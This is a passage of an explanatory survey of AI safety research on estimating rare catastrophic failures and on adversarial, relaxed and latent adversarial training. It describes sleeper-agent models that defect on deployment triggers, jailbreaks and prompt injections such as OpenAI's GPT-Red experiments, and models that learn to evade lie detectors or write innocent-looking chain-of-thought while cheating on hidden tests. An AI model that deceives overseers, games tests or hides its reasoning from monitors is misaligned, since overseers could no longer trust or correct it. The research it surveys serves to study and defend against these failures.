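These forecasts are estimates with no guaranteed margin of error. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer, and deployments in the main tests were at most about 1,000 times larger than their test sets. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which won't be true if an attacker adapts to the model. Jones and colleagues don't train against the forecast. A developer could train on the riskiest queries, but that would be a form of adversarial training.

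### Estimating failures that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that Christiano leads, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one. It wants to do this partly to detect a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Such a model will sometimes misjudge whether it is being tested. Testers may never see such a mistake, but the group argues that it would still be far more likely than a catastrophe from a harmless model, because catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident. Even an inaccurate estimate could therefore be enough to distinguish the two models.

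The approach needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably. The default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI as the detector and give it extra time to investigate. If the stronger model can find harmful actions that this detector can never recognise, even a perfect estimate of how often the detector will raise an alarm would not account for them.

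Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a language model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They used models with one, two and four layers and random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, which is usually too few to see the token ranked first even once by random sampling.

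Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose one in ten of the new samples produces the rare output, and each of those inputs is a million times more likely under the new distribution than under the original. The estimated probability of that output under the original distribution is then 0.1 divided by a million, or one in ten million.

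Activation extrapolation instead uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

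Both methods did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the outputs as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output.

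Neither method provides a bound. Developers could in principle train a model to lower either estimate. Training with importance sampling would essentially be adversarial training, since it uses the failures that the search finds, whereas training with activation extrapolation could reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has found.

A later comparison is less favourable to importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, a dangerous error in a safety test. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

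Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If activations pass each of eight thresholds one time in ten, given that they passed the previous one, the probability of passing all eight is 10⁻⁸. Its estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation but more scattered. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while activation extrapolation did better when underestimates counted much more. Their method also gives only an estimate, because it assumes a particular distribution of activations. They did not train a model against that estimate.

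All of these tests concern single tokens in small models. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a language model gives a harmful full answer to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct the estimate for the change. According to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, importance sampling in this setting is 10 to 20 times more efficient than ordinary sampling. Testing can therefore measure failures about one order of magnitude rarer, but deployments can be many orders of magnitude larger than tests.

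### Reading the risk from the weights

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more specific goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. The principle is a conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an algorithm can deduce the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. The explanation would be about as large as the network and might make no sense to a human.

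Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸ samples. But if the conditions share a cause, and so aren't independent after all, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

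Mistaken assumptions of independence are a serious problem for this approach. One early proposal was to approximate the distribution of activations one layer at a time. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that doesn't keep information about how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%. Accurate estimation for arbitrary networks is also at least NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. The group hopes instead for estimates good enough to reveal deliberate misbehaviour.

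The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are simple networks in which each layer feeds fully into the next. Without running the network on any input, their method calculates how each layer changes the inputs' averages and correlations, along with more complex statistics that capture departures from a bell curve.

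In one test, the method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695, its typical error was under 30%, whereas random sampling did worse than guessing zero. Wu and colleagues also proved that if the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough, a version of the method reduces the computation needed, compared with sampling, by a factor of the network's width. The theorem covers the average error over random networks, so it does not bound the risk from any particular network.

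Developers can train against this estimate because it changes smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to imitate a larger random one without running either on sample inputs. Their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The larger hope is to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that has never occurred in its training data.

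That will require a method that works on trained networks. Complex patterns that are negligible in a random network can become important during training, and the current method ignores most of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proposes giving the estimator extra information about which patterns to track and updating it after each training step. Training against an estimate also creates pressure to find models that the estimator wrongly rates as safe. The plan in the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore requires an estimator that stays reliable under this pressure.

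In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the plan as two bets. He thinks the first, that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, is very likely right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. He estimates that the group has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

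## Can searching for failures during training remove them?

A developer who finds an input that causes a catastrophe can train the model on it. In 2016, Christiano described an algorithm that repeats this until no such inputs remain. It is far too slow to run, so practical versions, called adversarial training, replace its exhaustive search with an adversary, a person or program that looks for inputs on which the model fails. Adversarial training has made language models much harder to attack, but nobody has shown that it removes every failure.

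### The hardening algorithm

Christiano's algorithm can "harden" any learning algorithm that updates an agent from episode to episode. Before each real episode, it does the following:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment, and have the oracle judge each transcript.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to the first step.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, begin the real episode.

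If the agent doesn't act at random, the real episode can't be catastrophic, because the search has already covered the environment the agent is about to enter. This is a worst-case guarantee over all environments.

Christiano argues that if the learner is competent, corrections cannot keep causing new failures forever, so the loop must end. A rough version of the argument counts rewards. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe gives −1. A policy that never makes catastrophic decisions would have earned at least 0 in the same situation, so each catastrophe puts the agent at least one point further behind that policy. A competent learner can only fall a limited distance behind, say 500 points, even when an opponent chooses its examples. In a real episode, the agent can gain at most one point on the safe policy. The search can therefore find at most 500 catastrophes, plus one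 for each real episode. The argument requires a safe policy to exist, which Christiano assumes.

The number of corrections is manageable, but searching for failures between corrections can take far too long. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the environment shows the agent one of two observations at each step. There are then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of observations. At a billion sequences a second, one complete search would take 40 trillion years.

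### Replacing the search with an adversary

Christiano's practical version is a game between the agent and an adversary that plays the part of the environment. They take turns, producing a transcript. If the transcript is catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1 and the adversary with a reward of +1. Otherwise, the adversary trains on it with a reward of −1. The real episode begins once the adversary has failed to cause a catastrophe N times in a row.

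With N at 1,000, the formula in Hubinger's essay gives about a 0.1% chance that the adversary would win the next game. But this figure covers only the risk from that adversary, and the real environment may be different. Christiano hopes that if a good enough adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either, but he doesn't think the method can work on its own.

Christiano mainly worries that failures may become harder and harder to find. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. The 25th then takes about a year and the 35th about a thousand years, so a search that ran a thousand times faster would find only about ten more failures in the same time. If deployment provides a million times as much experience as the search did, and failures turn up at the same rate, people will run into about twenty failures that the search never found. Christiano considers something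 like this inevitable because nature is so much more complex than any training procedure.

### Knowing where to look

An adversary can do much better if it has a rough idea of where the catastrophes are. *Online Learning 2* formalises a proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor in which a learner chooses between several policies. For each policy, the learner has a guess about which inputs are likely to be catastrophic. The guess only has to contain a "grain of truth", which means roughly that, for some known number a, it gives each catastrophic input at least 1/a of that input's probability among the policy's actual catastrophes.

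In the simplest case, every input is either catastrophic or harmless. If a policy has any catastrophic inputs, each input drawn from the guess has at least a 1/a chance of being catastrophic, however rare such inputs are in deployment. If a is 1,000, 3,000 draws without a catastrophe are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the policy has no catastrophic inputs. Random testing would need about three billion ordinary inputs to rule out a one-in-a-billion catastrophe with the same confidence.

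This would be a very strong high-confidence guarantee, but it depends entirely on the guess. If the guess assigns zero probability to some type of catastrophe, no number of draws will reveal it. *Online Learning 2* accepts that it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input. The learner must also be able to fail harmlessly during training, which would no longer be true of an AI system that could escape from its simulation.

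In a forum discussion of Christiano's ideas, a commenter raised the same difficulty, pointing out that developers have to find every way an agent could fail, while the agent only has to stumble on one of them to cause a catastrophe. The commenter thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but that it would be very hard to know that it had. They also expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries to the model than training does, and more still in complex environments.

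Christiano replied that the overhead might be modest if the required property is easy to satisfy and the task takes up most of the model's capacity. For example, a rule against exceeding 200 miles an hour is much simpler than driving. The commenter agreed that high overhead was not a clear obstacle. But even if a search adds little overhead, developers still need some reason to believe that it has missed no failures.

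### Avoiding injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. They counted any sentence that introduced a new injury as a catastrophe. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but it let people without special training act as the oracle.

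The team trained a classifier to filter the story model's output and left the model itself unchanged. The system sampled sentences until the classifier accepted one, rejecting any with more than about a 0.2% chance, by the classifier's estimate, of containing an injury. This filter rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but human raters still preferred the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

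Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the conservative filter, before any adversarial training, reduced the share of sentences with injuries in ordinary stories from about 2.4% to about 0.003%. This result may be hard to repeat on other tasks. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler explained that a story can continue in many equally good ways, so a filter can reject many continuations without reducing quality. He expects the same caution to reduce quality more on tasks that need a particular result.

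The team then hired contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, paraphrase them. In a third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After the team trained the classifier on the examples from all three rounds, Ziegler and colleagues compared it with the original:

| | Before adversarial training | After |
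|---|---|---|
| Minutes for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary stories | 2 | 2 |
| How often raters preferred the filtered sentence | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Failures took about twice as long to find. They seemed somewhat milder to a researcher who rated a small sample without knowing which classifier each failure came from. Attacks that beat the final classifier usually beat the earlier ones too, which suggests that training fixed old failures without creating many new ones. But a contractor could still find a failure in less than half an hour. Even if every further round of training doubled that time, it would take ten more rounds to reach about 440 hours.

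Training had no measurable effect on ordinary stories, because the original classifier already missed so few injuries that the best and worst versions differed by a single mistake in 100,000 examples. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that measuring reliability at this level by random sampling takes a very large number of examples, and that researchers need stronger attacks and better measurements before they can confidently rule out catastrophic failures.

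Later checks were less encouraging. One researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned from the contractors' examples. Even with the cutoff raised to 50%, it accepted over 99% of a held-out set of these examples, most of which contained injuries. The researchers suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag text that looked like the contractors' attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries in general.

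Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the AXRP interview. The team had hoped for many more nines of reliability, and he thought there were probably other attacks that the team had made little progress against. He would now define a catastrophe narrowly but train the model to avoid a wider class of behaviour, to leave a margin for error.

The Redwood result is also only weak evidence for or against Christiano's idea, because most of the failures were benign in his sense. The classifier was small and often didn't understand that a sentence implied an injury. Ziegler is more worried about catastrophes that require a specific and coherent series of actions. A system capable of carrying out such a plan should also be capable of learning not to, so adversarial training might work better in those cases.

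### Skill does not ensure robustness

Highly capable models can still have failures that an adversary can find. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, describes training an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The adversary won 97% of its games, although training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

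KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so its training already resembled Christiano's game. Winning against any opponent was its whole task, not an extra requirement. Yet this training didn't expose a weakness that a dedicated adversary could exploit almost every time. The same adversary could also beat other strong Go programs, which suggests that the weakness wasn't unique to KataGo.

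Making models larger seems to help when developers also use adversarial training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) reported that larger language models were clearly more robust than smaller ones after adversarial training, but that size made little difference for models trained only on ordinary data.

### Automated adversaries for language models

Human contractors can't find failures fast enough to train a large model, so developers increasingly use other language models as adversaries. Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to give harmful help that it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes.

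The simplest approach is to collect known attacks and train on them, but this offers little protection against an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, including three that used this kind of training. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

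*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares training against fixed attacks with training against an attacker that keeps learning. The model trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect at resisting them, but that resistance didn't carry over to unfamiliar tests. The model trained against a learning attacker improved more slowly but ended up substantially more robust. This training could also make a model too cautious. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with only about 53% of harmless requests. The researchers reduced this problem by letting the model reason privately before it answered.

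A good attacker needs training as well. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), models without safety guardrails made poor attackers, because being willing to cause harm didn't give them a strategy. A trained attacker that could use several turns of conversation succeeded 82–93% of the time against three models it had never trained against. Different models evidently share many weaknesses, so an attacker trained against one model can find failures in another.

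The benefit to the defender varies a lot between models. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) studies attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Training a Qwen model and an attacker against each other reduced the success rate of held-out attacks of this kind from 17% to 7.7%. Successful attacks also fell by 68% and 53% on two sets of harmful requests from outside the model's training distribution. For a Gemma model, the success rate of held-out multi-turn attacks fell only from 63% to 48.5%.

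### GPT-Red

OpenAI has tried the same approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. They describe this as the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

GPT-Red mainly learned to carry out prompt injections. As in Christiano's game, it earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defending models earned one for resisting. The defenders also had to complete their original tasks, so they couldn't earn the reward by doing nothing. When GPT-Red trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses led it to find a wider range.

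OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. To find out whether the model had learned more than those particular attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held entire datasets and all coding-agent tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

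Other results were better. In an exercise based on a public hacking contest, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time, and none of the contest's human-written attacks worked. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts at one especially hard type of attack, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, an older model that wasn't trained against GPT-Red or its predecessors.

These are much larger improvements than Redwood's, and they partly carry over to attacks absent from the model's training. But GPT-Red generated most of the attacks in these tests, so a high score is mainly evidence that GPT-5.6 resists attacks that GPT-Red can find. Wallace and colleagues note that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red does not generate. They also trained GPT-Red less on jailbreaks, attacks over several turns and attacks that use images. Older tests are of little help,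 because OpenAI's latest models were already scoring close to the maximum on the common ones, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which each more robust model provides better training for the next attacker, though they consider robustness "far from solved". Such a cycle could keep OpenAI's own attacker ahead of the people who attack its models, which would be valuable even without a guarantee. But OpenAI still wouldn't know when the search was complete, because GPT-Red could stop finding failures either when none were left or when it wasn't capable of finding the rest. GPT-Red also has to write out each attack in full, so it can't train a model against a situation it can describe but not produce.

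## What if the dangerous input cannot be produced during training?

Some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published the primes, but anyone could check them with one multiplication. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains them would pass every test, because no adversary could write that input. If someone later published the primes, the model could receive them in deployment.

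Hubinger is concerned about a model that behaves well only to get through training, because such a model would look for a sign of deployment that testers can't fake. That sign could be the date, since testers can type "2030" into a prompt but can't write the news and software that 2030 will bring. It could also be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. When Hubinger wrote in 2019, nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so testers couldn't even show that the trigger was possible.

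Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using a language in which a computer checks every step. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, also of Anthropic, used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Until that month, the public record was 829 bits. Factoring RSA-2048, which has 2,048 bits, would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit number, by the usual estimate for the best published method.

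Hubinger's argument depends only on some inputs being easier to check than to produce, so it still holds without the Riemann example. A model with the Riemann trigger could have passed every possible test in October 2026 and misbehaved in December, when a user pasted in the proof. Testers can now write that input, but a trigger could instead use any unsolved problem with a checkable answer.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

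Christiano's solution, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a class of situations instead of producing a concrete input. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Training then penalises the model if it would behave unacceptably in such a situation.

Christiano sets two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must still be "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them. It must also be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exist.

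These conditions are in tension, because allowing more kinds of description helps the adversary but makes the model's task harder. For example, the adversary could describe "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". Any model fails on that description by definition, so training could never remove the failure. Christiano would therefore allow only certain kinds of description, such as "an input that contains X".

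### The relaxed penalty

Hubinger's scheme uses an amplified version of the model as both adversary and judge. In the simplest case, this is a person who can consult the model while answering a question. The first version of the scheme has three steps:

1. The amplified model names a pseudo-input on which the model is particularly likely to behave unacceptably.
2. The amplified model judges whether the model is unacceptable on that pseudo-input.
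3. If so, the model receives a penalty of 1.

This version has two drawbacks. Developers have to define which descriptions are allowed, and a situation that will almost certainly never happen counts as much as one that happens every day. Hubinger therefore replaces the yes-or-no judgment with two probabilities. If α is the condition that the adversary names, the penalty is

P(α occurs in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α).

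The amplified model estimates both. Here are some invented numbers, taking the first probability as the chance that the condition ever occurs while the model is in use:

| Condition α | Chance that α occurs | Chance of an unacceptable act, given α | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors of RSA-2048 appear in an input | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| An input shows that the year is 2030 | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
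| Inputs arrive that would corrupt any model | 1 in a billion | 100% | 1 in a billion |

The adversary does best by naming the first condition. If training then cuts the model's chance of misbehaving when given the factors from 90% to 1%, the penalty for that condition falls to 0.05%, and the adversary should switch to the condition about the year 2030. Nobody has to factor RSA-2048. Developers also no longer need to ban unfair descriptions like the third one, because its low probability makes it nearly irrelevant.

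If the estimates were perfect, the adversary would be unnecessary. It could name the condition "an input on which the model misbehaves", so the second probability would be 100% and the first would equal the whole risk. Naming a specific condition is useful because real estimators miss things. Someone asked only for the overall risk might never think of RSA-2048, but once it is named, they can search the model for a stored copy of the number. Separating the two roles also lets developers reward the adversary directly for finding conditions under which the model is likely to misbehave.

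Estimating the second probability is difficult because nobody can run the model on the input. Hubinger gives two reasons for hope. First, a condition that the model cannot detect shouldn't affect its behaviour, so the estimator can ignore it. Second, the amplified model can query the model, so it should be able to identify every condition that the model can detect. If the estimates are right, they bound the probability of failure in deployment, including failure on inputs that nobody can yet write.

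### Models that could still get through

Hubinger considers models that misbehave at random, too rarely for tests to catch, and models that wait for a trigger ("conditional defection"). Making tests indistinguishable from deployment would help with both, but a deceptive model might still save its misbehaviour for the inputs that matter most to it, which may also be those where people have the most to lose.

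Some models learn or search for solutions while they run. A guarantee about the procedure that trained such a model doesn't automatically cover what the model later learns or finds. For example, a deceptive model asked to find a good policy for a task could favour policies that share its own goals.

A model may also behave well only because it has not worked out that deception would serve its goals. It might do so with more time to think or more information about its situation. So an overseer who finds nothing wrong today must also rule out that the model will start behaving badly later. This is especially hard if other AI systems are looking for situations that would cause the change.

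Finally, a model may contain its own version of the test for acceptability. That could be harmless, or the model could use it to predict which bad actions the overseer will miss. Hubinger suggests giving the overseer the model's training history so that it can check how this internal test developed.

### The recursion and oversight problems

Having the model help oversee itself creates two separate problems. The recursion problem is how to keep the amplified model acceptable when the model it consults is not. The oversight problem is how even an acceptable overseer could train an unacceptable model to be acceptable.

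Hubinger addresses the recursion problem by keeping humans involved and using an older, trusted version of the model as the overseer. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive the version it started from. The trusted version can then inspect it after 999 steps. If it finds a fault, it checks the version from halfway through and keeps halving the interval. About ten checks can find the step that introduced the fault, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. Developers then retrain from just before that step.

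This procedure doesn't have to work on a thoroughly deceptive model, as long as training never produces one. But it has to start from a trustworthy model, and developers would need to know how many steps are safe.

Hubinger divides the oversight problem into four conditions, where ε is the highest acceptable risk:

1. If the estimator puts a model's risk below ε, the true risk is below ε.
2. If a model's true risk is above ε, there is some condition α that would convince the estimator of this.
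3. The adversary can find that α without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a good model whose risk the estimator confidently puts below ε.

The second and third conditions are easier to meet if the estimator treats any model it doesn't understand as potentially unsafe. The adversary then only has to find a plausible way for the model to fail, and a bad model gets through only if it can make the estimator confident that it is safe. But this makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because the estimator will also reject a harmless model that nobody can understand.

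The approach therefore depends on whether a model exists that is competitive, acceptable and transparent enough for an overseer to verify that it is acceptable. Hubinger thinks the proposal mostly works if such a model exists and isn't too hard to find, and has little chance otherwise. Christiano had thought the main obstacle was building a good adversary, but in Hubinger's version much of that difficulty moves to the estimator.

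### What transparency would have to provide

Hubinger wants the overseer to know more about the model than the model knows about itself. That includes what the model believes about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations nobody can create, and what objective it pursues, if it has one. To learn this, developers could inspect the trained model, reward transparency during training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand.

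One possible design separates the model's objective from its knowledge and its search procedure, so that an overseer can check the objective directly. But capable models may not be divisible in this way. Another design has no objective. It only predicts, and a person uses its knowledge to make decisions. A commenter objected that accurate prediction may itself require search. For example, to forecast Apple's share price on the day the company unveils a new iPhone, a very powerful predictor might have to solve an engineering problem to work out whether Apple's engineers had solved it.

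### Perturbing a model's activations

Researchers have tested a simpler relaxation that doesn't require anyone to understand the model. In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into early layers f and later layers g, and trained it to minimise

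max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all changes δ of size at most ε.

Here x is an ordinary input, y is the correct output and L is the loss. The adversary finds the small change δ to the activations that increases the loss the most, and training adjusts the weights so that the output is correct anyway. This is a relaxation because some of the resulting activations correspond to no real input. To expose a model with the RSA-2048 trigger, the adversary would only need to produce the activations that represent the presence of the primes, without finding the primes themselves.

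The size limit ε creates the same conflict as Christiano's two conditions. If ε is too small, the adversary may never reach the activations that matter. If it is too large, the model has to give correct answers even when its internal information is badly scrambled. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose ε.

Researchers planted eight triggers in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean images. They compared methods by the area under the curve showing the best available tradeoffs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for triggers made of a patch of pixels. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of a picture, and about 1% on Redwood's task of recognising injuries in text.

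In the chatbot Llama 2, latent training removed the same planted triggers more effectively than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and less effectively on another. In some settings, both methods made the triggers more entrenched.

Hubinger and other researchers had seen something similar earlier in 2024, when they deliberately built a "sleeper agent" that behaved harmfully if its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues report in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) that adversarial training could even strengthen this behaviour. The sleeper agent experiment is evidence that training may fail to remove a date trigger like the one Hubinger imagined in 2019, but not that ordinary training would create one. Planted triggers have also become harder to spot. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning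 for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes attacks that use sentence structure or writing style as the trigger, and others that persist through further training.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an adversary that perturbs activations in several layers to push the model towards a particular harmful behaviour, rather than to make its answer worse in any way possible. They report that this made a standard training method much better at removing planted triggers, even without knowledge of the trigger and with only a vague description of the bad response. They consider their method a solution to the sleeper agent problem.

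That claim seems too strong, because developers still have to know roughly what the hidden behaviour looks like. Adding latent training also meant less improvement on ordinary prompts for one trigger, where the model's score rose from 2.64 to 3.08, compared with 3.56 under the standard method alone.

The method also helped against jailbreaks. On a Llama 3 model, attacks that write the start of the model's answer succeeded 49% of the time before extra training, 14% after training to refuse, and 7% after training that included attacks on activations. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks by hand.

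### Training against a lie detector

Latent training penalises only the model's outputs. Hubinger's penalty would also use what an overseer sees inside the model. A commenter objected that this could make matters worse, because a model trained to pass a test of acceptability may learn to pass it without becoming acceptable, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect.

Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns, but replied that the test has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. At that stage the model isn't trying to trick anyone, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits flaws in the test. Hubinger thought this was solvable, and hoped to use the test to enforce a property, such as myopia, that is easy to verify and rules out deception.

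In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector on a language model's activations, then used the detector to help label the rest. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector scores 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. Such a lie scores less than the truth, on average, once t is more than a third. But Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning, which lets the model try out its own answers. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, their models learned which lies it would miss and lied more than 85% of the time.

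Other choices led to honest models. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model also pushed lying towards zero, even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies. A method that learns only from a fixed set of answers kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

The results partly support Hubinger. Overfitting to the detector was a problem, but the developers could control it. However, the detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, so the model in training could evade it only by changing the wording of its answers. A model that could change the activations the detector reads would have another way to evade it. Cundy and Gleave also warn that larger models may need fewer examples to discover what a detector misses. They recommend keeping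 a separate detector out of training to check for evasion. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* likewise argues that a model is less likely to exploit a checking system that doesn't supply its training signal.

### Training against written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, which overseers can read without special tools. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so the reasoning may openly mention an intention to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Hubinger, warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this advantage may be fragile. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could make it less faithful, and rewarding answers for looking good could do the same indirectly, because the same weights produce both. They don't rule out supervising the reasoning, since that might improve a model's behaviour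 enough to justify some loss of visibility.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, gave a small model programming problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. The model could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible tests. When a monitor read its reasoning and penalised signs of cheating, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps. It then learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went back to cheating. On two other tasks, some concealment appeared even without a monitor in training, and adding a monitor increased it.

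Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. For each prompt, the model makes 16 attempts. The reward for one attempt is based on

log [P(output, given its own reasoning) / average P(output, given each attempt's reasoning)].

If an output has a probability of 60% given its own reasoning and 15% on average across all 16 attempts, the ratio is 4 and the reward is positive. If the reasoning is so generic that it could precede any output, the ratio is about 1 and the reward is about zero. Calculating the reward requires no labels for bad behaviour. With the extra reward, the model unlearned cheating on the programming task and never started cheating on a mathematics task, but it still cheated sometimes on the third task.

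The reward has a theoretical gap because reasoning must reveal something about the output to help a monitor, but it can reveal a lot and still omit the fact the monitor needs. A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues told a larger model how the reward worked, it copied more often, but they found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of cases.

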